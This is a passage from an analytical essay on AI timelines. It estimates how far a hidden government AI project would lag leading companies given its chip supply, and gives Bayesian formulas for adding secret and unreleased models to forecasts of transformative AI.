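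Spending since then is consistent with those forecasts. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing power in the second quarter. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure. Josh You (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. If each dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power as it did a year earlier, threefold growth in spending means almost fourfold growth in computing power.

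A hidden project would have no customers to serve, so the fairest comparison is with research and training, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. If the share is still a half, OpenAI will have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents for this work at the end of 2026. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a project that has always had a fixed fraction of this, and has to develop its own algorithms, is behind by

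years = ln(3.5 million / size of project) / ln(4)

If the project can copy all of OpenAI's algorithms, it lags only because its training runs are smaller. The 4 in the formula then becomes about 15, the yearly growth factor of effective compute in that model.

| Size of the hidden project (H100-equivalents) | How far behind with its own algorithms | How far behind with the leader's algorithms |
|---|---|---|
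| 10,000 (the smallest site satellites reliably find) | 4.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 100,000 (one site that would be difficult to hide) | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 165,000 (a quarter of the median for smuggled chips) | 2.2 years | 1.1 years |
| 660,000 (all smuggled chips, median) | 1.2 years | 7 months |
| 1 million (all unaccounted chips) | 11 months | 6 months |
| 1.6 million (all smuggled chips, upper end) | 7 months | 3 months |

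The results depend less on the estimate of OpenAI's computing power than on the estimate of the project's size. If OpenAI has only 2.5 million H100-equivalents for research and training, each figure in the middle column falls by about three months.

The comparison would have been much less reassuring at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had only about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and training. A project with all of the missing million would have had more. The table also uses the 2025 figure for missing and smuggled chips. If the missing million had grown as fast as the world's total, it would be about 2.5 million by the end of 2026, or 70% of what OpenAI uses for research and training. Epoch AI's estimate of yearly smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025, although authorities have since disrupted several large operations.

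The estimate that a hidden project is one to two years behind therefore depends on the evidence that buyers are scattered. If a state has secretly gathered most of the missing chips, the gap should be much smaller.

China's known developers offer a check on the model. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips is added to the legal supply. That is roughly as many as OpenAI alone had, and many Chinese companies had to share them. Yet Chinese models have tended to be only about half a year behind American ones. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* similarly describes Chinese laboratories as "not far behind" on model intelligence despite a large gap in computing power. If the best-equipped Chinese developer had a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, the model would put it 1.2 years behind with its own algorithms and seven months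 behind with OpenAI's. The second figure is closer to the actual gap, probably because Chinese developers learn much from American work. A hidden project could do the same, so the right-hand column is more realistic as long as companies' methods keep spreading.

If those methods stopped spreading, the gap would widen. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress depends on labour and on computing power for research:

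software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

A project with 660,000 H100-equivalents would have 19% of OpenAI's computing power for research and training. If it had as many equally good researchers, its algorithms would improve 47% as fast as OpenAI's. But AI researchers need chips to run, so a project that relied on them would also have less labour. If its labour fell in proportion to its chips, its algorithms would improve only 19% as fast.

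Secrecy greatly limits how much computing power a programme can have. Berg and Ho thought an American national project could pool 27 million H100-equivalents, which would be 40 times the median estimate for all the chips smuggled to China.

### Stolen models, cheaper algorithms and known data centres

The limits in the table don't apply to a project that steals its model. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, can take up terabytes, but AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes an attack on a leading American technology company's AI data centre in which the attackers stole intellectual property, though it isn't clear whether they took a model. A thief without enough chips to build on a stolen model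 would soon fall behind again unless it could keep stealing newer ones.

Better secret algorithms could also make up for having fewer chips. If companies' algorithms improve threefold a year, a project with 165,000 H100-equivalents would need a lead of about 2.8 years to match OpenAI through algorithms alone, and one with 660,000 would need about 1.5 years.

Ordinary algorithmic progress also reduces the number of chips needed for a given capability. In a race, this doesn't help a hidden project catch up, because the leading companies benefit too. But if those companies have agreed to stop at some limit, a hidden project that would otherwise stay two years behind could reach that limit and go past it. This is why the AI Futures Project studied diversion in a scenario with a treaty.

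Counting chips is least useful for detecting secret work inside a known data centre, where every chip has a known owner and none is missing. At the end of 2025, the five American developers with the most computing power together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. Much of the rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems and other ordinary uses, but outsiders cannot check all of it. Google alone owned about five million H100-equivalents, so a secret programme of 250,000 would have needed only 5% of its chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could look for implausible explanations, such as a major AI company claiming to use $1 billion of computing power on weather simulations. Forecasters do not have an inspector's access, so they can apply the limits in the table only to a project that has its own supply of chips.

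## How should secret projects be given a weight in the estimate?

To account for secrecy, a forecaster can first move the forecast earlier to reflect unreleased models at known companies, then add a small probability for projects that nobody outside knows about. With the illustrative numbers used here, the first step adds nearly 7 percentage points to the chance that transformative AI exists by a given date, and the second adds between 0.05 and just over 2 points.

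### From release to existence

Let G(t) be the chance that the public can use AI of some capability by date t, and F(t) the chance that a known company has it by then, released or not. If companies release each model a fixed time g after it first exists, then

F(t) = G(t + g)

because whatever the public gets in the period g after t must already exist at t. Suppose a forecaster gives a 43.3% chance of release by the end of 2029, and that this chance is rising by 20 points a year. If g is four months, the upper end of the estimate for Anthropic in 2026, then

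F = 43.3% + 20 × 4/12 ≈ 50%

The date always moves by four months, but the change in probability depends on how steeply the curve is rising. In 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) gave a 25% chance by January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by May 2030. Their curve rose by about 20 percentage points a year before the median and 8 points a year after it, so a four-month shift changed the probability by 6.6 points before the median and 2.7 points after it.

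In its June 2026 update, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which collects predictions from Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold, gave a 32% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2028 and 55% before 2030. The chance rises by 11.5 points a year between those dates, so a four-month correction for secrecy would shift the forecast by 3.8 points. For the late 2030s, the correction is too small to matter. The same list gives 80% for AGI before 2039 and 78% before 2040, which can't both be right, so the error in the forecasts is larger than any correction for secrecy.

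The forecaster should use the gap she expects at date t, which may differ from today's. If she thinks companies will be holding models back for nine months by 2029, the first step adds 15 points instead of 6.7.

### Which date does the forecast refer to?

The full shift is right only for forecasts of when a system will be publicly released, but the best-known AGI question is about when one will be announced. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus forecasters when such a system would be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Their median was October 2033 in autumn 2025 and September 2032 in March 2026, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

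Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the same question, sets out the rules in full. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to unmask it, assemble a model car from written instructions, and score highly on two sets of test questions. The question resolves when somebody demonstrates such a system, its developers credibly state that they have one, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts decides by majority that one exists. In every case, the date used is the day a talk, paper, press release or other public report first described the system and its capabilities.

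The question therefore requires public evidence and uses the date of the announcement. If a company reveals in 2032 that it has had AGI since 2030, the answer is 2032. A project that is never revealed doesn't count. Under the same rules, practical public-key cryptography would date from its publication in 1977, even though GCHQ had it in 1973.

Companies can announce a model well before they release it, so the right shift for this question is the time between a model's existence and its announcement, which is shorter than the time until its release. At 20 points a year, the delay before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview comes to 2 to 3.5 points, and the delay before the public got a model of that class comes to almost 6.

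Some forecasts need no shift for secret projects because they already predict when a system will be developed. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) based its definition of AGI on a Metaculus question but forecast when somebody would develop a system capable of passing that question's test. The AI Futures Model likewise estimates when capabilities will exist inside a leading company.

### Adding hidden projects

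Hidden projects can add to the estimate only where the known companies haven't succeeded, so the chance that anyone at all has transformative AI by date t is

P(t) = F(t) + [1 − F(t)] × q × h(t)

Here q is the chance that a hidden frontier project exists, given that outsiders haven't seen one, and h(t) is the chance that it has succeeded by t if the known companies haven't.

Bayes' rule gives q. Let p be the chance a reader would give to a hidden project from motives and history alone, before considering whether anyone has found one. Let d be the chance that the public would know about the project by now if it existed. Then

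q = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

The top of the fraction is the chance that a project exists and has escaped notice. The bottom is the total chance of seeing no sign of a project, including the case where none exists. The table applies the formula to two imaginary readers who both put F at 50%. All the inputs are illustrative.

| | Sceptical reader | Suspicious reader |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of a hidden project (p) | 5% | 30% |
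| Chance that the public would know by now (d) | 80% | 30% |
| Chance of a hidden project after seeing none (q) | 1% | 23% |
| Chance that it has succeeded if known companies haven't (h) | 10% | 20% |
| Addition to the 50% | 0.05 points | 2.3 points |
| Equivalent change in the date, at 20 points a year | About one day | About six weeks |

The suspicious reader adds more than 40 times as much as the sceptic, but their totals are 52.3% and 50.05%, a difference that would affect very few decisions.

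Two figures could be mistaken for p. The US government controlled about 28% of important past innovations when they first appeared, but that is too high for p because many of those projects were public. The workshop on the government's role in AI gave a 4% chance that a single government laboratory would build the first system that makes AI research ten times as fast. This is the chance that such a laboratory both exists and wins, so multiplying it by h would count the difficulty of winning twice.

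The 4% is more useful as a check on the result. If half of all possible arrivals come by date t, there is about a 2% chance that a government laboratory has won by then. Secret projects must add less than that to the estimate, because in some of those cases a known company catches up before t. The suspicious reader's 2.3 points is therefore somewhat high for the United States alone, though China could account for some of it.

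The predictions that AI Digest collects need similar care. They give a 19% chance that the US government builds the first AGI-level system and a 23% chance that China achieves AGI first. China's leading developers are well known, so most of the 23% already belongs in F.

People also post percentages for undisclosed AGI online without any method, such as 20–25% for a system that a government keeps secret for national security. A reader can test such a number by working out the q and h it requires. To add 20 points when F is 50%, q × h has to be 40%. With the suspicious reader's q of 23%, even certain success (h = 100%) would add only 11.5 points. If h were as high as 50%, q would have to be 80%, and a reader who thought the public had a 30% chance of finding out would need a prior of 85%.

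### When silence is evidence

In his 2007 essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky discusses a notorious misreading of silence, recounted in a book by the psychologist Robyn Dawes. At a congressional hearing in February 1942, a questioner pointed out to Earl Warren, later governor of California, that Japanese-Americans had committed no sabotage. Warren replied that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation" and said it convinced him that sabotage was coming. The government later interned Japanese-Americans.

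The lack of sabotage should have made Warren less worried. Secret saboteurs might wait for the right moment, but a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs. How much less worried he should have been depends on how likely saboteurs were to have acted by then.

A defender of Warren could say that he meant a group with orders to do nothing until an invasion, which would be just as quiet as no group at all. Anyone who believes in a perfectly concealed AI project can make the same defence. The table shows what happens to that defence when outsiders look and find nothing.

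| Possibility | Chance before looking | Chance of finding nothing | Chance after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden project | 90% | 100% | 93.8% |
| A project with ordinary secrecy | 5% | 20% | 1.0% |
| A perfectly concealed project | 5% | 100% | 5.2% |

The total chance of a hidden project falls from 10% to about 6%. The perfectly concealed project becomes very slightly more likely, but only because the ordinary one has become less so. Its odds relative to no project are still 1 to 18 and will stay there however long the search goes on. If a theory predicts that nobody will find any evidence, finding none can't favour it over the simpler theory that there is nothing to find. Any support for it has to come from elsewhere, such as a government's motives or an unexplained chip shortage.

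Webster comes close to this kind of theory with his suggestion about Beijing Military City. But he also argues that China would want one enormous campus, because training slows when chips have to communicate over long distances, and such a campus is much easier to find than many small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think rewards for whistleblowers would also help expose hidden sites. If Webster is right about the campus, the lack of evidence should count against his theory at least a little.

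Silence can also be evidence that a secret project exists, if outsiders had good reason to expect news. Georgy Flyorov, for example, had good reason to expect papers on nuclear fission, so it was evidence of a secret project when Western physicists stopped publishing them. Silence about hidden AI projects is different, because everybody would expect it if there were no such projects.

A lack of public reports is weak evidence against a secret project if nobody has looked, if the project would look like ordinary business, or if those who found it would keep quiet. Suppose there is an 80% chance that some intelligence agency would notice a hidden project, but only a 40% chance that the news would then reach the public. The chance that the public would learn of the project, d, is then 32%. That is close to the suspicious reader's figure, even though an agency would probably know.

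The value of d also rises the longer a project runs. If a project has a 3% chance of being exposed each month, d is about 31% after one year and 77% after four. Hearing nothing is therefore weak evidence that no secret project began last winter, but much stronger evidence that none has been running since 2022.

OECD's *US Approves $9 Billion for AI Chips Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the US government secretly approved $9 billion to help agencies such as the NSA and the CIA get AI chips and infrastructure. At Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $8.2 billion for a 200-megawatt campus, that would pay for about 220 megawatts, or roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 6% of the computing power OpenAI probably has for research and training at the end of 2026. A project with that much computing power that relied on its own algorithms would be about two years behind.

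A single leak isn't enough to estimate what share of such programmes stay secret. It is more useful for showing that a shortage of chips had forced the agencies to rely on models from Anthropic, a company the government had officially blacklisted as a threat to national security. Agencies with a better model of their own would have had little need to do that, so the report is a reason to lower q for the United States.

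### A hidden project's chances of being first

If a hidden project is always a year behind the known companies, h is zero, because the project never has anything they lack. The project must have some chance of being ahead for h to be above zero.

Suppose a reader gives a 10% chance that a hidden project is a year ahead, perhaps because of a brilliant idea or far more chips than anyone suspects. F is 50% and rising by 20 points a year. If the known companies haven't succeeded by t, there is a 20/50 = 40% chance that they will in the following year, and in those cases a project a year ahead has already succeeded. So

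h = 10% × 40% = 4%

The suspicious reader's 20% would require an even chance that the project is a year ahead. That seems much too high for a project that probably has less than a fifth of OpenAI's research computing power. Lowering h to 4% reduces the suspicious reader's addition from 2.3 points to just under half a point.

A reader also can't choose the chances of discovery and success independently, because a project with more chips is more likely to succeed but easier to find. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% chance that there is a small secret project and a 5% chance that there is a large one instead. The small project would have a 30% chance of being discovered and a 1% chance of succeeding, and the large one would have an 80% chance of being discovered and a 15% chance of succeeding. If no project is discovered, the chances that they exist fall to about 16% and 1%. Together they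 then add about 0.3 percentage points to the estimated chance of success.

Theft makes h depend on F. A government that steals a finished model gets it later than the company that built it, and F already includes that company's success. A thief can be first only by stealing an unfinished model and completing it before its owner does, or by continuing the work after the owner has stopped.

A thief may gain more from stealing AI methods than from stealing a model. A RAND report counts algorithmic insights among the most strategically valuable assets in AI. It finds that for language models evaluated between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. A project that stole eight months' worth of better methods could therefore reach the same performance with about half the computing power.

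Because thieves do best when the known companies are doing well, a forecaster who estimates F and h separately will probably make the addition too large. Suppose transformative AI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, F is 80% and h is 30%, partly because there is more to steal. If it is hard, F is 20% and h is 2%. The simple averages are 50% and 16%, and with q at 23% they give an addition of 1.8 points. Working out each case first and then averaging gives

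23% × (0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2%) / 2 ≈ 0.9 points

or half as much. The definition of h includes the condition that the known companies have failed so far, and they are most likely to have failed if transformative AI is hard to build, which is bad news for the hidden project as well.

If the known companies paused their research, hidden projects would matter more, because F would stop rising while h kept growing. If F stayed at 50% and h reached 50%, the suspicious reader would have to add almost six points.

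The AI Futures Project considered this danger for the deal between the United States and China in *AI 2040*. A covert project would win only if it stayed undetected and progressed fast enough, and the group put the chance of both at less than 10% in the scenario. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group expects inspectors to trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

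One reader objected on the group's blog that China might run a covert project anyway, because signing the deal would slow the United States down whether or not the project succeeded. That is a good reason to raise p, the chance that China tries, but not the 10% chance that a project wins once China has started it. The low figure also depends on inspectors and control of new chips. If American companies paused alone, their Chinese competitors could continue openly, and F would have to include them.

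### How much to defer to insiders

Employees of AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, so their forecasts already take those models into account. If an Anthropic researcher predicts that a capability will first exist in 2028, moving the date to 2027 to account for Anthropic's private models would count those models twice. But a forecast that includes private knowledge can still need the first step. If the researcher instead predicts that customers will have the capability in 2028, it will exist some months before they get it.

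Insiders know far less about hidden projects. An Anthropic engineer has no special access to a laboratory in Beijing, so the second step applies to her forecast as much as to anyone else's.

The harder problem is that insiders often have money at stake. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of frontier companies expect AGI within one to four years. They also warn that most of the evidence on how much AI helps with AI research comes from employees with an incentive to emphasise its contribution. They want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organisations they make forecasts about.

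The past accuracy of company leaders' forecasts gives a rough idea of how much to discount them. By Benjamin Todd's count, developments they expected within six months usually took one to three times as long. Multiplying their forecasts of one to four years by the same factor gives a range of one to 12 years, which is hardly narrower than the range outsiders already believe. But a correction based on six-month predictions may not hold over several years.

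It would be better to compare people who have the same information but different interests. Suppose outsiders give a 40% chance of transformative AI by 2030, a company's chief executive gives 80%, and independent evaluators who have seen the company's internal data give 50%. The evaluators are 10 points above the outsiders, which suggests that information explains about a quarter of the 40-point gap between the outsiders and the chief executive. The rest could come from financial interest, or from the kind of people who choose to run AI companies. In this case an outsider should move to about 50%.

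METR's study of Anthropic is the closest real example, although it estimated the speed of progress rather than a date. The study broadly supported what the company had said about itself, so there is reason to discount Anthropic's statements on that subject less than usual. It doesn't show that Anthropic's longer forecasts are equally reliable.

Companies may also have reasons to make AI sound less advanced than it is. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report made AI's contribution to research sound smaller than the private version did. A company might do this to avoid regulation or to keep rivals from racing harder. An outsider who automatically moves every insider's predicted date later will therefore sometimes adjust in the wrong direction.

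Even if insiders had no financial motive, their private information wouldn't settle when transformative AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Knowing about new models a few months early helps most in forecasting the next year or two. It helps much less in judging whether transformative AI will take five years or fifteen, because that depends mainly on how much further AI has to go, which insiders don't know either.
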